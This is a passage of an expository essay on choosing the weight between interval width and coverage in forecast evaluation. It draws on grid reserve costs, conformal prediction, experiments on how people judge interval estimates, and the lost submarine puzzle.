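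Refitting is the obvious response when errors grow, and a coverage requirement then works better than a fixed weight because the multiplier rises with the errors. He and colleagues refit their network on German demand data from the first five months of 2023, using a window of 200 quarter-hours that moves forward 100 at a time. Coverage on the test period was 95.3%. The window covers only about two days, so a network fitted on Thursday and Friday has to forecast Saturday, and the overall figure would hide poor coverage at the weekend.

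Online versions of conformal prediction drop the assumption about the data. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, raises its nominal coverage level after a miss and lowers it slightly after a hit. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) explains that the method guarantees coverage on average over time instead of for each new case, and that short intervals are a secondary aim. A forecaster could reach 90% average coverage by issuing the whole number line on nine days out of ten and an empty interval on the tenth.

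Adding width to the goal brings back the conflict between coverage and width. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) considers a forecaster who must issue an interval every day, and compares those intervals with the best fixed interval in hindsight. If the days are exchangeable, the forecaster can get arbitrarily close to the target coverage over a long period with intervals no longer than this benchmark. If the sequence can be anything, any method that keeps its average length within a given factor of the benchmark will exceed the target miss rate on some sequences, by a multiple that depends on that factor.

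## What can justify a choice of weight

Every method that removes the weight needs another number in its place, such as a nominal coverage level, a cap on width or a limit on how far outcomes may fall outside the interval. Forecasters have to choose that number too, and they usually follow convention. There are good reasons to think that neither the weight nor its replacement can be derived from the forecasts and outcomes alone.

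### The argument that an unexplained weight is arbitrary

The argument has three premises:

- Width and coverage have different units, so adding them requires a rate of exchange.
- Forecasts and outcomes do not determine that rate.
- The rate changes which interval or model comes out best.

If all three hold, an author who sets a weight without a reason from outside the data has made an arbitrary choice, and the published result depends on it. Kabaila describes the same problem in terms of decision theory, which finds the best action under one loss function. A confidence set has two, one for its size and one for failing to cover, and someone has to combine them before the theory applies.

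Dividing the width by σ or by the range of outcomes makes it a pure number, like coverage, but doesn't determine how much extra width a gain in coverage is worth. A hospital can express waiting times and misdiagnoses as percentages of last year's figures and still not know how much extra waiting is worth one misdiagnosis. A weight of 1 on normalised terms is not necessarily neutral either. In the wind power study by Wan and colleagues, its meaning depended on the capacity of the wind farm. The interval score is a better answer because it measures both width and misses in the unit of the outcome, though its factor of 2/α still depends on someone's choice of α.

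Authors choose many settings by their performance on held-out data, but they can choose λ this way only after deciding what good performance means. Tuning on the interval score for 90% intervals will give one value, tuning on the interval score for 95% intervals a larger one, and tuning on CWC perhaps a third.

A deeper objection is that some comparisons hold for every user. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) study a provider who must choose between two probability forecasters, both possibly miscalibrated, for users with different aims. They define the informativeness gap as the largest normalised payoff advantage that one forecaster has over the other across all decision tasks. If one forecaster is at least as good for every task, the provider doesn't need to weigh some users' gains against others' losses, just as nobody needs a weight to prefer intervals that are both narrower and higher in coverage.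 If each forecaster is better for some tasks, the provider can still pick the one with the larger maximum advantage, but that gives priority to the users with the most at stake in the comparison, which is a value judgement that the data alone cannot settle.

The choice of weight often doesn't change the result. Any sufficiently large weight on a one-sided coverage penalty gives the nominal coverage, and if the model can produce the true quantiles, adding a coverage term to the interval score changes nothing. In these cases, an author can justify the weight by showing that the result stays the same over a wide range of weights, but must then justify the nominal level, because that level determines the interval. When the model is wrong, as most are, the weight matters again.

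Wherever the weight or the nominal level makes a difference, the reason for choosing it therefore has to come from what the intervals will be used for.

### When the cost grows with the size of the miss

An electricity grid operator has to keep supply equal to demand. The amount conventional power plants will have to produce tomorrow, demand minus wind power, is uncertain, so the operator pays some plants to be ready to produce more and others to be ready to produce less. This standby capacity is called reserve. If the forecast interval runs from l to u, the operator can buy enough reserve to cover any outcome inside it.

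Suppose each megawatt of reserve costs 5, whether or not the operator uses it, and each megawatt beyond the reserves costs 100. With d as the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval, the total cost is

5 × (u − l) + 100 × d

The operator's cost divided by 5 is width + 20d, which is the interval score for α = 0.1, so the operator should plan with the equal-tailed 90% interval. Each tail then has a probability of 5%, which is the price of a megawatt of reserve divided by the cost of a megawatt missed.

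Small changes to the contract change the best interval. If the operator pays 5 per megawatt only for reserve that stays unused, each tail should hold 5/105, or 4.8%. If instead reserve for cutting back costs only 2 per megawatt, and surplus power that the grid can't absorb costs 20, the lower tail should hold 10%. With 5% in the upper tail, the best interval then covers 85% and is not equal-tailed.

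Pinson (2013), in *Wind Energy*, works through a related problem for a company that sells wind power a day ahead and later settles the difference between what it sold and what it produced. If each unit of surplus loses the company 5 and each unit of deficit 15, it should offer the amount its output has a 25% chance of falling below, from 5/(5 + 15). This is the newsvendor problem, named after a newspaper seller who must decide how many copies to stock. The two unit costs change from hour to hour, so the company has to forecast them as well as its output.

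Pinson sets reserves in the same way, with one cost function for producing more and another for cutting back. The relevant uncertainty combines errors in the demand forecast, errors in the wind forecast and plant failures, and Pinson warns that the best reserve is difficult to link to particular quantiles of the wind forecast. Suppose the demand and wind errors are normal and independent, with standard deviations of 300 and 400 megawatts, and that no plants fail. The combined error then has a standard deviation of 500 megawatts, and it exceeds a reserve of 822 megawatts 5% of the time. Adding the two errors' separate 95% quantiles gives a reserve of 1,151 megawatts, which the combined error exceeds only about 1% of the time. A cost ratio thus justifies a nominal level for the quantity that the decision depends on, but not for each forecast that goes into it.

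### The nominal level is a weight

The same reasoning also gives the weight implied by a nominal level. A planner who asks for 95% intervals, and penalizes misses in proportion to their size, is acting as if each unit by which an outcome falls outside the interval were 40 times as bad as a unit of width. Taking the nominal level from convention therefore implies a judgment about how bad misses are relative to width, even if the planner has never thought about it.

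An author who knows the cost ratio to within a factor of two can justify a nominal level well enough for most purposes. Suppose an operator plans with 90% intervals because shortfalls seem to cost 100 per megawatt, but the true figure is 50 or 200. The best levels would have been 80% and 95%, respectively. For a normal forecast, the operator's expected cost is about 6% above the minimum in either case.

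### When every miss costs the same

Some misses cost a fixed sum whatever their size. Suppose a regulator fines the operator 10,000 whenever the reserves are insufficient, by one megawatt or by a thousand, and there is no other cost for a miss. The operator's expected cost is

5 × width + 10,000 × (1 − coverage)

Dividing by 5 gives the linear objective, width − λ × coverage, plus a constant that doesn't affect the choice. Here λ is 2,000 megawatts, and this weight is justified because it is the fine divided by the price of reserve.

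The table shows the best coverage for normal forecasts under three kinds of cost. In the last column, the operator pays both the fine and 100 for each megawatt missed.

| σ (megawatts) | 100 per megawatt missed | Fine of 10,000 per miss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 95.8% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 90% | 83.8% | 94.3% |
| 800 | 90% | 0% | 92.1% |

If the operator faces only the fine, coverage should fall as uncertainty rises, because each megawatt of reserve then prevents fewer fines. At σ = 800, the first 100 megawatts of reserve would cost 500 and lower the expected fine by 498, so buying none is rational. The collapse to zero width in Casella's paradox is a sound decision for this operator, although nobody should publish the result as a 95% interval.

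The last column shows the effect of adding a hit-or-miss term to the interval score. Coverage still falls as uncertainty rises, but only towards 90%, because large misses continue to incur large penalties. The weight on that term represents the fixed loss from a miss divided by the loss per unit of width.

### What people prefer

Many intervals have no price list behind them. A forecaster could then try to learn the rate from the people who use the intervals.

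The psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster ran the best-known experiments. In *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990), participants imagined being a senator who had asked two aides for a quick estimate of federal spending on education in 1987. One aide said $20 to 40 billion and the other said $18 to 20 billion. The senator later learned that the answer was $22.5 billion. *Overconfidence as Truth Approximation* (Cevolani and Coraci, 2025) reports that about 80% of participants would rather consult the second aide in future, although that aide's narrower range did not contain the answer.

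Yaniv and Foster (1997) recall in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* that about 90% of respondents preferred "140–150" to "50–300" as an estimate of the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, which was 159. People don't always prefer the narrower interval, though. For a true value of 713, they preferred 600–800 to 800–850.

Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, had participants rank estimates in three studies and found that an additive model fitted the rankings. With t as the true value, m as the midpoint of the interval and g as its width, the model is

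L = |t − m|/g + b × ln(g)

A lower L is better. The first term is the error relative to the interval's width, and b is the weight on width. *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison* (Isengildina and Mattos, 2015) gives the 1995 estimate of b as 0.74. With that value, "140–150" scores 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.1 and "50–300" scores 0.06 + 4.09 = 4.15, so the narrower interval scores better, which matches the majority's preference.

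The model implies a level of coverage, even though L has no coverage term. Expected L is lowest when the interval's width equals the expected absolute error divided by b. For a normal forecast centred on the mean, that width is 0.80σ/0.74 = 1.08σ. With that width, a forecaster using this weight to please readers would cover only 41% of outcomes.

The rate varies between groups. Isengildina and Mattos asked 39 students to imagine that they had bought ten shares at $45 each. The students chose between share price forecasts that differed in width, in what they cost, and in whether they contained the eventual price. The estimate of b was 1.46, about twice the earlier one, which implies a coverage of about 21%. In a version of the model that accounted for whether the forecast contained the final price, students would pay about $4 more for one that did, and about $2.50 less for each extra dollar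 of width. Those two figures alone give a λ of about $1.70. With that weight, the linear objective selects an interval of zero width once σ exceeds about 67 cents, which is very little uncertainty for a $45 share over six months. Isengildina and Mattos advise caution because the values depend on the $30 reference price they gave the students.

Preferences also depend on when and how researchers ask. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, showed 250 people two forecasts of how far lava would flow from a volcano, one of 25 to 35 km and the other of 5 to 55 km. Before the eruption, 88% thought the geologist with the narrow range conveyed more certainty, and 87% thought this geologist used the more advanced models. After the lava flowed 45 km, people rated the wide forecast 5.3 out of 7 for correctness and the narrow one 3.2.

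In a second experiment, on flooding, the narrow range carried a probability of 50% and the wide one 90%, so both could have come from the same forecast distribution. When the water went beyond the narrow range but not the wide one, the wide forecast still got ratings of about 6, and the narrow one got between 2.6 and 3.9. Readers marked the 50% interval down for missing, although it should miss half the time. This seems to contradict Yaniv and Foster, whose participants preferred narrow misses to wide hits, but those participants were choosing an adviser rather than rating how correct a forecast was.

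### Overconfidence, or a wish to be informative

People also give intervals that are much too narrow. Yaniv and Foster's 1997 article describes three studies in which students answered the same 42 general-knowledge questions in different ways:

| Instruction | Students | Intervals containing the answer | Median factor needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a scale, as if a friend had asked | 44 | 55% | 9 |
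| Give a 95% interval | 43 | 43% | 17 |
| Give a best guess, plus or minus an error | 44 | 45% | 15 |

The last column shows how many times wider the intervals would have had to be. At a factor of 17, someone who put the population of the United States at 200 to 260 million would have to give a range from below zero to 740 million.

The usual explanation for intervals that are too narrow is overconfidence, in which people think they know more than they do. If so, the remedy is to widen the intervals. The blog post *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) does this for an estimate of the American football player Tom Brady's career passing yardage. The intuitive range was 20,000 to 100,000 yards, and widening it by half on a logarithmic scale gave 13,000 to 150,000. Both ranges contained the true figure, 89,214.

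Another explanation, from Yaniv and Foster, is that people are expected to be informative in conversation, and listeners reward a precise answer at once but discover an error only later. On this account, a listener can use the width of a narrow interval to judge roughly how large the error will be. In their data, wider intervals did go with larger errors, with an average correlation of about 0.76 in the 95% study. Asking for a 95% interval also didn't produce significantly wider intervals than the other instructions did, which suggests that the students gave the kind of estimate they would give in conversation and paid little attention to the percentage.

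*Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Ackerman and Goldsmith, 2008) supports this with a model in which people have minimum standards for both confidence and informativeness. People who know too little to meet both often give up the confidence standard, even when they are free to answer as coarsely as they like. If they can answer "don't know", they may do so to escape the conflict, much as the grid operator can with an empty interval. In earlier experiments it describes, people gave more precise answers when the payoff for precision rose, so the rate at which they trade confidence for precision depends on the incentives and isn't a fixed trait.

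In *Good Guesses* (2021), the philosophers Dorst and Mandelkern extend the idea to guesses in general, which they think aim at the best trade-off between accuracy and informativity. Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, argues that their way of combining the two violates some plausible constraints on good guesses, and proposes another. As with tuning forecast intervals, it is easier to agree that there is a trade-off than on its form.

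Cevolani and Coraci argue that narrow intervals can be a rational way to approach the truth. They score an interval by the average distance between its points and the true value. But an interval's best point always scores at least as well as the whole interval, because the interval can't be closer to the truth on average than that point is. In their simulation, with values from 1 to 100 equally likely, the single value 51 scores 0.75 and a central 90% interval scores 0.68. People who followed this measure would give a single value instead of an interval, so it doesn't explain why they settle on widths that contain the answer about half of the time.

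Overconfidence also depends on how the question is asked. According to *effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), Soll and Klayman found more overconfidence when they asked for one 80% interval than when they asked separately for a lower and an upper bound, each at 90%. This is consistent with people narrowing their intervals to be informative, since a single bound has no width. Soll and Klayman attributed the difference to people drawing on more evidence when they consider each bound in turn, so the result doesn't decide between the two explanations.

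Paying people by the interval score for 95% intervals would be a better test. This would remove the reward for sounding precise, and people would do best by reporting their true 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. Any undercoverage that remained would be hard to explain by conversational norms. Whatever the cause, intervals with 43% coverage don't meet a request for 95% intervals, even if they would be sensible answers in ordinary conversation.

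### Whether a preference can justify a weight

Preferences are evidence about what users want, so an author writing for those users can reasonably take them into account. They justify a weight if the people who hold them will bear the consequences of misses and understand them. In the studies above, students judged facts or imaginary shares, mostly after seeing the answer, and online volunteers judged invented disasters. The rates inferred from their judgments imply coverage of 41% or 21%, and no hospital or grid operator would adopt either level just because students preferred it. The experiments show how the participants weighted coverage against width, but they don't justify that weight for anyone else.

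Experiments with readers can also justify a nominal level if the interval is meant to help them picture the whole distribution. In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, participants saw intervals and then estimated how likely future values were to fall within various distances of the mean. They more often imagined a distribution that was too spread out, or nearly flat, when the intervals had a low α than when they had a moderate α such as 0.25. A newspaper might therefore do better with a 75% interval than with a 99% one.

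### The lost submarine

A puzzle that Morey and colleagues used in 2016 to argue against confidence intervals shows most clearly how much a stated purpose can settle. A submarine 100 metres long lies on the seabed with a rescue hatch at its exact centre. Two bubbles rise from random points along its length, and the rescuers see where they surface. The best single estimate of the hatch's position is halfway between the bubbles. The hatch must also lie within 50 metres of each bubble, so its possible positions span 100 metres minus the distance between the bubbles. That span is 10 metres if the bubbles are 90 metres apart, and 90 metres if they are 10 metres apart.

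Morey and colleagues derived four different 50% intervals from four accepted statistical principles, and took the disagreement as a sign that confidence intervals are unreliable. Almudevar (2026), in *Revisiting the Lost Submarine Problem*, replies that the rescue crew hasn't said what the interval is for. If they will make a single attempt at the best estimate, the interval doesn't affect what they do. If they will search the whole interval, its length matters, and two versions of that purpose give different answers.

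In one version, the crew wants the shortest search on average that gives a 50% chance of success. The best rule is to search the entire possible range when the bubbles are at least 29 metres apart, and otherwise not to search. The crew then succeeds only in the cases that need the least searching, a result Almudevar calls "rather surprising". In the other version, the length of the search matters only if it succeeds, because a longer search delays the rescue. The best rule is then to search 15 metres on each side of the estimate, or the whole possible range if that is smaller. The table compares both rules with the central half of the possible range, one of the four original intervals. All three contain the hatch half of the time.

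| Rule | Average length | Average length when it contains the hatch |
|---|---|---|
| Whole range or nothing | 24 m | 47 m |
| 15 m on each side at most | 28 m | 28 m |
| Central half of the range | 33 m | 33 m |

Each purpose has one winner, and the interval that looks most natural wins neither comparison.

Almudevar's solution takes the 50% as given and uses the purpose only to decide how to distribute it. Choosing the level requires a weight. If a rescue is worth λ metres of searching, the crew should search the whole range when it is shorter than λ and otherwise not search at all. The rule in the top row corresponds to λ = 71 metres. A crew that would rather search 100 metres than give up has a λ above 100, so it always searches the whole range and always finds the hatch. The top-row rule looks odd because it comes from a 50% target that no real crew would set.

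In *Confidence as Forecast*, Lee (2026) treats the stated level as a forecast of whether the interval contains the unknown value. Among forecasts that are the same for every data set, the nominal level has the best expected score under any proper scoring rule, but a forecast that uses features of the data can do better. For example, the interval between the two bubbles contains the hatch 50% of the time overall. When the bubbles are 10 metres apart, the hatch could be anywhere in a 90-metre range, so the interval has an 11% chance of containing it. When they are 50 metres or more apart, the interval is certain to contain it. A crew that knows the distance should use these figures instead of 50%.

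### What to report

An author choosing a weight should first state what it means in practical terms, such as "We accept up to 20 megawatts of extra width for one more percentage point of coverage." An engineer can dispute that statement, but can learn very little from "λ = 0.3" if the width is normalised and the penalty squared. The full formula belongs next to the practical statement.

The author should then give the reason for the weight, which may be a ratio of costs, a regulation, the wishes of known users or a nominal level that the intervals have to meet. An author who chose the weight because it worked well on validation data should say so and name the criterion. If there is no reason, saying so takes little effort and warns readers not to take the ranking of methods too seriously.

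Readers also need to know how far the weight could move before the result changed. For two candidate models and a plain reward for coverage, the switching point is the difference in width divided by the difference in coverage. Suppose one model covers 88% with an average width of 700 megawatts, and another covers 93% with 840. The ranking changes at 140/0.05 = 2,800 megawatts. An operator with a λ of 2,000 should take the narrower model, and would switch only if the fine rose from 10,000 to 14,000. If sampling error makes the five-point difference uncertain by three points either way, the switching point could be anywhere from 1,750 to 7,000. That range includes the operator's 2,000, so the data don't settle the choice, and the author should say so.

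Average width can hide a method's poor intervals on hard cases. Owen points out that root mean squared width penalises intervals whose widths vary a lot. Widths of 0 and 10 have the same average as widths of 5 and 5, but their root mean squares are 7.1 and 5. Some variation is right when cases differ in difficulty, so the root mean square is most useful alongside coverage for each kind of case. If an author also publishes the bounds and outcomes, readers who value coverage and width differently can apply their own weight.
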